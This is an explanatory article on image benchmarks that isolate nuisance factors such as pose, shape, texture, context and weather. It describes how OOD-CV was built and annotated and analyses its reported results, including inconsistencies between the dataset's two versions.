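# Real-photograph benchmarks that isolate single nuisance factors such as pose, shape, texture and weather

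## Nuisance factors, distribution shift and what an average accuracy leaves out

An image benchmark is a fixed collection of photographs on which researchers compare computer vision models. Most benchmarks label each photograph only with the name of the object in it. A few also record what is unusual about the photograph, such as an object lying on its side, an odd shape or falling snow. Researchers can use that extra label to sort a model's mistakes by circumstance and look for a cause.

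The usual task is image classification. A classifier takes a photograph and returns one name, such as "car", "chair" or "boat", from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a training set, a large collection of photographs labeled with the correct names, and then run it on a test set of photographs not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test photographs that get the correct name. For years the main benchmark was ImageNet, particularly its 1,000-class version, ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and another 50,000 that researchers commonly use for testing.

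### When test photographs differ from training photographs

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *OOD-CV* that a decade of progress in deep learning has relied on the assumption that training and test photographs are independent and identically distributed (IID), which loosely means that they come from the same collection. If a hundred thousand photographs are shuffled and ten thousand set aside for testing, those ten thousand form an IID test set. Accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on further photographs from that collection, but it may be far off for photographs from elsewhere.

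A classifier trained only on photographs of ordinary cars, upright and on roads in clear weather, could misclassify a car that differs from them in just one respect. The car might be resting on its roof after a crash (pose), custom-built with the outline of a shoe (shape), painted in zebra stripes (texture), standing on the carpet of a hotel lobby (context) or out in a snowstorm (weather). Context, also called background, is whatever surrounds the object. Anyone would recognize the car in all five photographs.

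A difference of this sort between training and test data is a distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two forms in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets from practical applications. In the first, the test data come from a source absent from training, as when a tumour detector is used in a new hospital. In the second, the test data contain only kinds of data seen in training, but in different proportions. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, though its training set included both. Koh and colleagues add that the line between the two forms can blur, since some kinds of data may be present in training but very rare. Any large collection of car photographs, for instance, probably includes a few taken in snow, so a condition described as new is often only rare.

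Shifts also differ in whether they introduce new classes. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term semantic shift for test objects whose class was absent from training, and covariate shift for familiar classes that look different. If x is the image and y is its correct class, a covariate shift changes the distribution P(x) but not P(y|x). All five cars are examples of covariate shift.

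### Nuisance factors

A nuisance factor is a property of an image, such as a car's pose or the presence of snow, that can change without changing the correct label. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives a stricter, information-theoretic definition: a nuisance is any random variable n that affects the image x but is independent of the answer y. The mutual information I(y; n) is then zero, so knowing n does not help in guessing y. The paper also proves that there is always such an n for which x = f(y, n), which means that the answer and the nuisance together determine the whole image.

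Collections of real photographs often break the strict condition. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that cows tend to stand in green pasture. A classifier can therefore often get "cow" right from the grass. It will do well on an IID test set, where the cows also stand on grass, but may fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The background carries information about the label, even though changing the background never turns a cow into something else, so the looser definition, about what *can* change, suits photographs better.

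What counts as a nuisance also depends on the task. *Visual Representations* (2014) gives the example of viewpoint, which is a nuisance for detecting an object but essential information for a robot that has to steer around one. Of the five factors in the car example, shape and 3D pose are geometric, while texture, context and weather are appearance factors.

For their dataset, Zhao and colleagues call a photograph out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs in at least one respect from a reference distribution, the training photographs that define what is ordinary. Whether a photograph is OOD therefore depends on which training photographs it is compared with. A photograph of a car in a snowstorm is OOD for a classifier trained only on photographs from southern California, but ordinary for one trained on photographs of Finnish winters.

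### Foundation models and their unknown training data

Anyone can inspect the reference distribution of a classifier trained on a public dataset, but this is harder with foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) coined the term for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In vision, the broad data are mostly web images and their captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an early example of such a model.

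*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP does zero-shot classification, which means choosing among class names without training on labelled examples from the benchmark. One network, the image encoder, turns the photograph into a list of numbers. A second network, the text encoder, does the same for one sentence per class, by default "A photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP picks the class whose numbers align most closely with the photograph's. This method scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network that had trained on them.

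Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that whether a photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a foundation model may depend on the training stage. These models are trained in several stages, each with its own data, so an input can be ordinary for one stage and new for another. Outsiders can often see only part of the pretraining data, or none of it.

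Some well-known robustness test sets predate CLIP and its web-scale training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) notes that ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, was designed with ImageNet-1k as the reference training set. A web collection of hundreds of millions of images may well contain similar drawings. The paper found that removing the most similar images from CLIP's training data lowered accuracy only marginally, so near-copies are not the main explanation for its high scores. The training distribution still matters, though. CLIP scored only 88% on a standard set of handwritten digits, worse than a simple regression on the raw pixels, and its developers found almost no images resembling those digits in its training data.

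### ImageNet-A, a test set of failures

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a test set of hard photographs, by keeping unmodified photographs that a chosen classifier got wrong. They called these photographs natural adversarial examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding classes so similar that confusing them would not be a serious error, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. For each class they downloaded photographs from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, using the tags that users had supplied. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The first filter removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A second filter allowed at most 15 photographs for each confusion, such as that between Persian cat and lynx, so that no single confusion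 would dominate. Graduate students then selected clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs downloaded, 8,925 passed the first filter, 1,452 passed the second, and 80 were selected. The whole set has 7,500 photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

The images were also difficult for networks that had not been used in the filtering. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, scored around 2%, whereas ordinary classifiers typically got 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) has since reported 92.6% on ImageNet-A for a zero-shot model.

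A low score on ImageNet-A shows that a model fails on photographs that people can recognize. It doesn't show why, because the filter used to select the photographs checked only for wrong answers and did not record their causes. One of the 80 dragonflies might be in the set because of the camera angle, its small size in the frame, wings that blend into a leaf, or all three.

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested explanations for the errors. Classifiers seemed to rely too heavily on colour, texture and backgrounds that often accompany a class, for example by associating wood with nails and snow with shovels. A swimming alligator was classified as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. These observations are useful, but nobody labelled the individual photographs with them, so the dataset doesn't show how many of the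 7,500 involve a background and how many a pose. Even a count would be hard to interpret, since the mix of difficulties depends on which images two ResNet-50s misclassified. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues object that ImageNet-A cannot isolate the nuisance factor. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) complain that average accuracy captures a model's mistakes but offers no direction for reducing them.

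### Accuracy per factor, drop and error ratio

Factor labels allow finer measures than average accuracy. The simplest is accuracy per factor, measured on only the photographs that have that factor. Another is the drop, which is accuracy on the IID test set minus accuracy on photographs in which the factor is new, in percentage points. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the IID test set and 75% on photographs with new weather has a drop of 15 points for weather.

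Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use a different comparison, the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them in snow, and a model makes 200 errors, 40 of them on the snowy photographs. Its error rate is 40% in snow and 20% overall, so the error ratio for snow is 2. Equivalently, snow appears in 10% of the photographs and twice that share, 20%, of the errors. A ratio of 1 means that the model errs as often with the factor as overall, and a model that is perfectly robust in this sense would have a ratio of 1 for every factor.

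The drop and the error ratio can rank models differently. Suppose a factor is so rare that accuracy on all photographs is nearly the same as accuracy on the IID test set. When the factor is present, one model's accuracy falls from 98% to 94% and another's from 70% to 60%. The first model has the smaller drop, 4 percentage points against 10, but the larger error ratio, because its error rate triples while the other model's rises by a third.

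The ratio of a model's error rate on one factor to its overall error rate also has an upper limit. A model that gets 40% of all photographs wrong cannot have a ratio above 2.5, because no error rate exceeds 100%. If each photograph has exactly one factor label, the average of the ratios, weighted by each factor's share of the photographs, must be 1. The ratios therefore show where a model does worse than its own average, and a poor model can have the same ratios as a good one.

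### Two models with the same average

Now suppose a test set of 1,000 photographs divides into five equal subsets of 200, one for each factor in the car example. Two imaginary models produce these results:

| Factor that is new | Model A, accuracy | Model B, accuracy | Model A, error ratio | Model B, error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50% | 95% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Shape | 60% | 90% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
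| Texture | 90% | 60% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Context | 95% | 50% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Weather | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All photographs | 75% | 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each model's five accuracies sum to 375, so both models average 75. They would still perform differently in use, because model A misses half the cars in unusual poses and model B misses half the cars in unusual places. Their developers would also need to fix different problems.

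The tie depends on the subsets being equal in size. If photographs with new poses made up 60% of the test set and each other factor 10%, model A would score 62.5% and model B 85%. If photographs with new contexts made up the 60% instead, the scores would be reversed. A test set like ImageNet-A also mixes factors, but nobody has recorded the proportions.

Something similar happens with real language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs reversed their order between science questions and questions on art and sports. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reduced the share of overrepresented subject areas in 19 language benchmarks. Overall accuracy shifted substantially on some, including the medical test PubMedQA, and stayed fairly steady on others.

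For vision models, the arithmetic shows only that such pairs are possible. To find out whether they exist, researchers need photographs whose nuisance factors they know. Ideally, the photographs would also achieve isolation, meaning that two sets differ in one nuisance factor and in nothing else that affects accuracy. Researchers can obtain photographs with known factors in four ways. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for objects with one unusual property and sorted the results by factor. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had people label the factors in existing ImageNet photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that set the rotation, background and viewpoint. The fourth way is to photograph the same object again with one thing changed. This gives the most control but is practical only for a limited number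 of objects, as Zhao and colleagues note of laboratory recording.

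## How OOD-CV finds photographs in which one factor is new

Zhao and colleagues presented OOD-CV, their dataset of web photographs sorted by factor, at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. Their conference abstract uses an earlier name, ROBIN, so the dataset can appear under either name. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) roughly tripled the number of collected photographs in *OOD-CV-v2*.

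Researchers can use both versions to test models on classification, object detection (classifying an object and drawing a box around it) and 3D pose estimation (working out which way the object is turned).

### The reference photographs and the factors

Zhao and colleagues chose PASCAL3D+ as their reference distribution. This 2014 dataset contains photographs from ImageNet and an older benchmark, PASCAL VOC, and records each object's class, bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object) and 3D pose.

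The objects are all rigid, so three angles are enough to describe their pose. For a bus, these are how far around it the camera stands (azimuth), how far above or below it the camera is (elevation), and how far the bus is tilted within the picture (in-plane rotation). Three angles would not be enough for a cat, because its body can also bend.

OOD-CV has ten classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. Zhao and colleagues left out bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual photographs of them for every factor.

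OOD-CV takes its five factors (pose, shape, texture, context and weather) partly from earlier research on robust vision and partly from the idea that a photograph shows a 3D scene whose components can vary separately. The factors also had to account for much of the variety in real photographs, and a person had to be able to label them with reasonable effort. The factor labels don't cover lighting, camera quality or the object's size in the frame.

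### Searching and sorting

Zhao and colleagues searched for candidate photographs by pairing a class name with a word likely to bring up something strange, in queries such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman". They used Google for the 2022 version and added Chinese search phrases on Baidu for the second version.

A search phrase does not determine which factor is new in a photograph. The hot dog query might bring up a promotional car built like a sausage in a bun (new shape), a car with hot dogs painted on its doors (new texture) or a plain car next to a hot dog stand (probably no use). People therefore checked the results by hand, threw out photographs with no unusual factors or several, and sorted the rest by factor. When a class had fewer photographs than average, they searched for more.

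The 2022 version shows four of the rejected photographs as examples. All four have a new context, combined with a new shape in two, a new pose in one and a new texture in one. Four examples are too few to show how often such combinations occurred, but context may recur because unusual objects tend to appear in unusual settings. A sausage-shaped car, for example, is more likely to be in a parade than on a motorway. For a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues assembled test sets in which a geometric factor and another factor are both new.

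The search also tends to find images that are unusual in ways people describe, because search engines rely heavily on the text around an image. A Batman motorbike is easy to find if somebody has posted one and described it as such, but a motorbike in a slightly unusual shade of green is not. The photographs under texture are therefore probably more flamboyant than the new textures a model would usually encounter. This is hard to check because the full list of search phrases is missing from the appendix to which Zhao and colleagues refer readers.

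### Removing similar photographs from the training set

PASCAL3D+ already has some odd photographs, so an odd photograph from the web isn't necessarily new. Three annotators therefore went through all the training photographs and removed those that were too similar to the test photographs.

OOD-CV makes a condition new partly by removing photographs that show it from the training set. A drop in performance on snowy photographs therefore measures how much worse a model does on snow after training on few or no examples of it.

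In the 2022 version, Zhao and colleagues divided the remaining ordinary photographs into 8,532 for training and 2,133 for the IID test set. The second version has the same number of training photographs but 3,887 in the IID test set. Performance drops in the two versions are therefore measured against different IID test sets.

Some of the tested models had also trained on much more than these 8,532 photographs. Zhao and colleagues took classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the benchmark, so for these classifiers "new" means absent from the last round of training. The pose estimation models started from random weights and trained only on the benchmark, so PASCAL3D+ is a true reference distribution for them.

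### Why pose and shape needed a different method

The test photographs for texture, context and weather could come straight from the web. Pose is harder to search for because few people describe a photograph by its viewing angle. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the existing pose and shape annotations in PASCAL3D+ to split its photographs so that the poses and shapes in the test set do not overlap with those in the training set. They then added more photographs from the web.

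If the training photographs show chairs only from the front and the sides, a chair seen from behind has a new pose, even though the view is ordinary. Similarly, if every pickup truck is in the test set, a pickup truck has a new shape, however common it is on the road.

"New" has a firmer basis for pose and shape, where photographs qualify based on recorded annotations, than for the appearance factors, where people judged what looked unusual. The factors may therefore also differ in how extreme their photographs are. The pose set can include everyday views that happen to be missing from training, while the texture set contains photographs that somebody thought looked odd. This difference could partly explain a smaller drop in performance for pose than for texture.

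### Labels and their cost

Each photograph needed a class, a bounding box and a 3D pose. The pose took the most work. An annotator picked the digital 3D model (CAD model) from PASCAL3D+ that most resembled the object, then marked several keypoints on the object in the photograph. For a car, these might be the wheels and the corners of the roof. The keypoints were used to align the CAD model with the object and find the object's orientation.

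The method is presumably least precise for the unusually shaped objects that make the dataset interesting. For a car shaped like a shoe, for example, an annotator still had to choose the nearest model of a normal car.

Five annotators did this work, and at least two others checked each annotation. At about 15 minutes per photograph, Zhao and colleagues put the total at more than 650 hours for the 2,632 photographs in the 2022 version and about 2,000 hours for the 7,983 in the second. For the second version they also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to draw boxes on the added photographs. Each photograph went to three workers, all with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

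Zhao and colleagues also used the boxes for classification, cropping each photograph to the object's box before giving it to a classifier. This removes much of the background, so the classifier gets less of a new context than a person looking at the whole photograph would.

### How many photographs there are

In the table, counts before a slash are from the 2022 version and counts after it are from OOD-CV-v2. Only the OOD-CV-v2 counts include occlusion, where something in front of the object hides part of it.

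| Class | Pose | Shape | Texture | Context | Weather | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 40 / 215 | 27 / 464 | 66 / 101 | 79 / 176 | 108 / 262 | 746 |
| Bicycle | 70 / 207 | 64 / 253 | 28 / 72 | 78 / 244 | 113 / 154 | 446 |
| Boat | 82 / 171 | 30 / 93 | 29 / 106 | 30 / 230 | 76 / 183 | 683 |
| Bus | 18 / 131 | 83 / 165 | 82 / 149 | 4 / 289 | 30 / 90 | 315 |
| Car | 24 / 242 | 159 / 151 | 40 / 58 | 20 / 120 | 83 / 191 | 1,804 |
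| Chair | 40 / 103 | 40 / 594 | 42 / 302 | 17 / 251 | 0 / 54 | 251 |
| Dining table | 65 / 41 | 22 / 164 | 18 / 294 | 59 / 29 | 0 / 15 | 724 |
| Motorbike | 108 / 193 | 89 / 111 | 76 / 71 | 27 / 83 | 97 / 154 | 396 |
| Sofa | 28 / 49 | 15 / 153 | 24 / 111 | 60 / 138 | 0 / 12 | 75 |
| Train | 42 / 74 | 34 / 102 | 130 / 118 | 70 / 83 | 66 / 167 | 339 |
| All classes | 517 / 1,426 | 563 / 2,250 | 535 / 1,382 | 444 / 1,643 | 573 / 1,282 | 5,779 |

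The 2022 version has 2,632 photographs with a new factor, an average of about 53 for each of the 50 combinations of class and factor. Some combinations have far fewer. There are only four buses in new contexts, so a single mistake lowers accuracy on them by 25 points. Chairs, dining tables and sofas have no weather photographs because Zhao and colleagues found such images hard to find.

Furniture is mostly kept indoors, so a photograph of a sofa in the snow usually shows new surroundings as well as new weather, and a strict filter should reject it. The second version of OOD-CV adds weather photographs for the three classes that had none, with 54 chairs, 15 dining tables and 12 sofas. With 12 sofa photographs, one mistake lowers accuracy on that class by more than 8 percentage points. The mix of classes also differs between factors, so a model's scores on two factors can differ even if it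 handles both equally well.

Five combinations of object category and factor have fewer photographs in OOD-CV-v2 than in the first version, including dining tables in new contexts (down from 59 to 29) and trains with new textures (down from 130 to 118), so the second version is not simply the first with photographs added. Some photographs may have been moved to another factor or dropped. The counts may also cover different selections, since the number of photographs varies by task and the second version's figures are for classification only. Either way, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

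Zhao and colleagues also report the size of the increase inconsistently. Their introduction gives 6,557 additional annotated images, but going from 2,632 to 7,983 adds only 5,351.

### Occlusion, the pasted factor

Zhao and colleagues made the occluded pictures by cutting people, animals and plants out of photographs in MS-COCO, another labelled dataset, and pasting them onto photographs from PASCAL3D+. The cut-outs cover 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings.

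Unlike a web search, pasting a sheep across a photograph of a bus leaves the bus, its pose and the street unchanged, and lets the researchers know what share of the bus is hidden. But the pasted sheep may be the wrong size, lit from the wrong side or unnaturally sharp at the edges, and any of these flaws might cause errors in a model that copes well with a real sheep in front of a real bus.

These composites make up 5,779 of the 13,762 out-of-distribution images in OOD-CV-v2, or 42%, so an average over the whole set depends heavily on images that no camera took. They also inflate the average number of images per class and factor, which Zhao and colleagues give as 229. Without occlusion the average is 160, still well above the 50 they give for ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with digitally added noise, blur and similar damage.

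Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) published *OOD-CV-v2* in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. The abstract mentions the same ten classes but only the five photographic factors, not occlusion.

### The rule against outside data

The organisers of the OOD-CV challenge, a public competition held alongside the 2022 conference, already listed occlusion as a sixth factor. They gave every team the same training set and banned outside data. They say this restriction let them design a test set in which each photograph is new in one specific respect. They kept the final test set private.

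They also capped accuracy on the IID test set, at 91.1% for classification, and rejected any model above the cap. They set the cap by training a baseline model five times and adding three standard deviations to its mean accuracy. To win, a team therefore needed a classifier that lost less accuracy when a factor was new, not just one that was better at everything.

Using a foundation model such as CLIP inherently breaks the rule on outside data. Researchers can still run CLIP on OOD-CV and get a score for each factor. But a photo of a Batman motorbike that they could find through Google in 2021 may well be in CLIP's training data, so they can no longer use PASCAL3D+ to identify which photos are new to the model.

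## What OOD-CV measured across factors, tasks and training methods

Most published scores on OOD-CV come from ResNet-50 and other networks of its era, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. They are still useful for comparing factors, because Zhao and colleagues know which photographs these networks were trained on and ran much the same experiments on both versions of the dataset.

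### How each task is scored

For classification, the score is accuracy. Detection is harder to score because a detector can return any number of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence. At the 50% overlap threshold, a box counts as correct if its class is right and the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. For each class, researchers rank the detector's boxes by confidence and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Its mean over the ten classes is the mean average precision at 50% overlap, or mAP@50.

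The second version of OOD-CV reports "mAP" without stating an overlap threshold, which usually means the score is averaged over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. This would explain why the same detector scores 72.6 on ordinary photographs in the first version and 40.6 in the second.

For pose estimation, the score is the share of objects whose estimated orientation is within 30 degrees (π/6 radians) of the annotated one. Mistaking the back of a bus for the front, for example, is an error of 180 degrees and counts as wrong.

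The drop works the same way for all three measures.

### ResNet-50 and the changed order of the factors

| New factor | First version, accuracy | First version, drop | Second version, accuracy | Second version, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (IID test set) | 85.2% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Shape | 73.2% | 12.0 | 68.7% | 15.2 |
| Pose | 73.8% | 11.4 | 76.1% | 7.8 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 9.0 | 67.6% | 16.3 |
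| Context | 78.7% | 6.5 | 65.1% | 18.8 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 16.0 | 71.5% | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 58.5% | 25.4 |

In the first version of OOD-CV, ResNet-50's performance dropped most in new weather and least in new contexts. In the second version, context caused the largest drop of the five shared factors and pose the smallest. Eight of the ten pairs of these factors changed order between versions.

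Accuracy rose by 2.3 points each on weather and pose, but fell by 4.5 points on shape, 8.6 on texture and 13.6 on context. Chance can explain the weather change but not the context change. The first version had 444 context photographs, so the choice of photographs alone would typically move the context score by about 2 points.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how they trained the network, which might have affected the results for some factors more than others. They raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the network, from 0.0001 to 0.03 and made the batches four times as large. MobileNetV3-Large, a smaller network designed for phones, has the same order of factors as ResNet-50 in the second version, though, with drops of 19.3 points for context, 17.2 for texture, 15.2 for shape, 14.8 for weather and 8.2 for pose.

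The 2022 challenge provides better evidence that the photographs themselves affect the results. In *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023) report running much the same system on two test sets. Texture was the system's best factor on the first set, at 97.4%, but its worst on the second, at 77.5%.

So a "context" score is specific to one collection of photographs with new contexts. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues concluded from the small context drop that ResNet-50 relies little on context and more on the overall gist of the image, which weather changes a lot. The same reasoning applied to the second version would suggest that ResNet-50 relies heavily on context. The second paper gives no new interpretation; the sentence where it should appear breaks off after "The results suggest that the model". A different mix of classes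 may explain part of the change.

Accuracy drops most under occlusion, by 25.4 points. The second paper's text gives the drop as 15.4 points, which doesn't match the accuracies in its table.

### Other tasks have other worst factors

For detection, Zhao and colleagues mainly used Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. For pose estimation, they used a version of ResNet-50, called Res50-Specific, that divides the possible orientations into bins and picks one.

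| New factor | Detection, first version (mAP@50) | Drop | Detection, second version (mAP) | Drop | Pose estimation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (IID test set) | 72.6 | – | 40.6 | – | 62.4% | – |
| Shape | 61.6 | 11.0 | 34.9 | 5.7 | 43.5% | 18.9 |
| Pose | 62.4 | 10.2 | 30.4 | 10.2 | 45.2% | 17.2 |
| Texture | 56.3 | 16.3 | 34.6 | 6.0 | 51.4% | 11.0 |
| Context | 35.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 50.8% | 11.6 |
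| Weather | 50.7 | 21.9 | 28.3 | 12.3 | 49.5% | 12.9 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 10.0 | 30.6 | 41.6% | 20.8 |

Among the five shared factors, context hurts detection most in both versions, followed by weather. This ranking is more consistent than the one for classification. It makes sense because a detector has to find the object in the whole photograph, whereas the classifiers received a crop with much of the background removed.

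The size of the context effect is less certain. The second paper's text repeats the 37-point drop from the first version, but its table shows a drop of 13.6 points. The two measures have different scales, so proportions are a fairer comparison. With a new context, Faster R-CNN kept 49% of its ordinary score in the first version and 67% in the second.

Apart from occlusion, new shapes and poses hurt pose estimation most. This is plausible, since the model has to infer a geometric property from an unfamiliar outline or angle. However, the evidence comes from only one set of results. Zhao and colleagues write that they re-ran all their experiments on the larger dataset, but the Res50-Specific scores for the five shared factors are identical to the decimal in both papers.

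A related task, 6D pose estimation, requires a model to detect an object and estimate its position and orientation. New poses lowered accuracy on this task by far the most. A system built on Faster R-CNN estimated 52.4% of orientations to within 30 degrees of the correct value on ordinary photographs, 43.0% on photographs with new textures, and only 14.6% on photographs with new poses.

The ranking of factors therefore depends on the task as well as the photographs. A developer trying to make a detector more robust would learn little from ResNet-50's classification scores.

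### Does augmentation help only with appearance?

Data augmentation alters training images at random so that a network trains on more varied examples. Zhao and colleagues tried several forms. AugMix blends each image with heavily distorted copies of itself, and style transfer repaints images in the textures of artworks. Adversarial training makes small pixel changes designed to cause errors. PixMix, which they added in the second version, blends in fractals and other intricate pictures.

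The first version of OOD-CV concluded that augmentation helps with the appearance factors (texture, context and weather) but not with the geometric factors (shape and pose), and can slightly reduce performance on those. Its explanation is that these methods mostly alter how an image looks and leave the object's geometry alone. The table gives the change in points from adding augmentation to the baseline model. The two detection columns use different measures.

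| New factor | AugMix, classification, first version | AugMix, classification, second version | AugMix, pose estimation | Style transfer, detection, first version | Style transfer, detection, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (IID test set) | +2.4 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Shape | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Pose | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Texture | +5.9 | −0.5 | +5.3 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
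| Context | +3.9 | +1.7 | +3.9 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| Weather | +6.0 | +3.0 | +6.1 | +2.8 | +5.1 |

The AugMix results in the first version fit the claim well. AugMix raised scores on the appearance factors by 3.9 to 6.0 points and barely changed those on shape and pose. The small losses on these two factors are not good evidence of harm, because ResNet-50's shape score has a margin of ±1.9 points.

In the second version, the texture gain and the geometric losses disappear. The gain on weather is half as large, and the gain on context is less than half as large. PixMix did slightly better than AugMix, gaining 4.1 points on weather and 1.8 on context, but only 0.3 on texture. Style transfer, which alters texture more directly than the other methods, raised accuracy on new textures by only 0.7 points and lowered it on every other factor, including weather. The second paper still states that augmentation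 slightly reduces performance on new shapes and poses "in all our experiments", which its tables contradict.

In the second version, style transfer improved detection on every factor, but more on the appearance factors than on the others. PixMix did the same and also raised the occlusion score from 10.0 to 18.5.

Together, the two versions support a narrower claim than the original one. Augmentation usually helps with weather, often helps somewhat with context, and does little for shape and pose in classification. Whether it helps with texture seems to depend on the textures.

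Zhao and colleagues also reported that AugMix helps small networks less than large ones, but the weather results in the second version don't support this. AugMix's gain on weather was 3.2 points for MobileNetV3-Large and 6.0 for ResNet-50 in the first version, and 3.1 and 3.0 in the second.

### Transformers and models with a built-in 3D object

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. A transformer instead combines information from different patches of the image. Some earlier research had found transformers more robust, so Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, in all three tasks. They trained each model five times. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs in classification, but under new factors the two models lost about the same amount of accuracy, and the differences were within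 the variation between runs.

Later results suggest that a classifier's training recipe may matter more than whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on AI-generated images with changes such as snow or a cartoon style. It measured how much accuracy each model lost relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower is better. An early transformer, ViT, scored 0.93, worse than the convolutional ResNet-152 at 0.79. DeiT3, a transformer of the same size as ViT with a newer training recipe, scored 0.61, better than the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt at 0.69.

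Representing objects explicitly in 3D made a clearer difference. The pose estimator NeMo represents each class as a 3D mesh with learned features on its surface, and estimates a pose by rotating the mesh until those features match the ones in the photograph. NeMo was 51.7% accurate on new shapes and 56.9% on new poses, compared with 43.5% and 45.2% for Res50-Specific. On texture, context and weather, it was only 0.3 to 1.2 points better.

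NeMo also scored 4.3 points higher than Res50-Specific on ordinary photographs, which complicates comparing how far their scores dropped. NeMo's score dropped less for pose (9.8 points against 17.2) and shape (15.0 against 18.9). It dropped more for weather (16.9 against 12.9), because NeMo scored barely higher than Res50-Specific on snowy photographs. A user who cares about the number of correct answers would still choose NeMo for both ordinary and snowy photographs.

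Adding AugMix to NeMo raised its weather score from 49.8% to 56.7%, and Zhao and colleagues report that NeMo kept its advantage on shape and pose. They take this as a sign that researchers can work on the two groups of factors separately and combine the results.

NeMo's occlusion score is 62.2% in one table of the second paper and 50.8% in another, both well above Res50-Specific's 41.6%.

A 3D representation doesn't always help much with new poses. In 6D pose estimation, C2F-NF, a model with 3D features, got 15.9% of orientations right when the pose was new, compared with 14.6% for the Faster R-CNN system. It was 6.3 points better than that system on ordinary photographs but slightly worse on new shapes.

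For classification, *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network that stores each class as a box-shaped cloud of small 3D blobs, each with its own features. The network names an object by finding the class whose features best match those in the photograph. If something hides half a bicycle, the features of the other half can still match. Jesslen and colleagues report that NOVUM is much more robust on OOD-CV than standard convolutional networks and transformers. However, it has an advantage in training because it learns from annotated 3D poses, while an ordinary classifier needs only class names.

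Zhao and colleagues also tested whether RCNet, a 3D model, could get both the class and the pose right. It did so on 50.2% of photographs with new contexts, compared with 15.5% for ResNet-50, and on 55.3% of those with new weather, compared with 23.4%. Context and weather are appearance factors, so a 3D representation can help with more than geometry.

### When two factors are new

In the first version, ResNet-50 scored 60.7% on Zhao and colleagues' test set for objects in both a new pose and a new context. A car on its roof in a hotel lobby would be an example.

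There are two simple ways to predict that number from the single-factor results. One is to add the drops. A new pose lowers accuracy by 11.4 points and a new context lowers it by 6.5, so accuracy should fall from 85.2% to 67.3% when both change. The other is to multiply the fractions of accuracy that remain. ResNet-50 keeps 86.6% of its accuracy with a new pose (73.8/85.2) and 92.4% with a new context (78.7/85.2). If the two effects are independent, it should keep 86.6% × 92.4%, or about 80%, when both change, for an accuracy of about 68%. The measured 60.7% is roughly 7 points below both predictions.

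The other combinations for classification also came out below the sum of the drops:

| New factors | First version, measured | First version, predicted by adding drops | Second version, measured | Second version, predicted by adding drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 62.8% | 64.2% | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Shape and context | 63.6% | 66.7% | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| Shape and weather | 51.2% | 57.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
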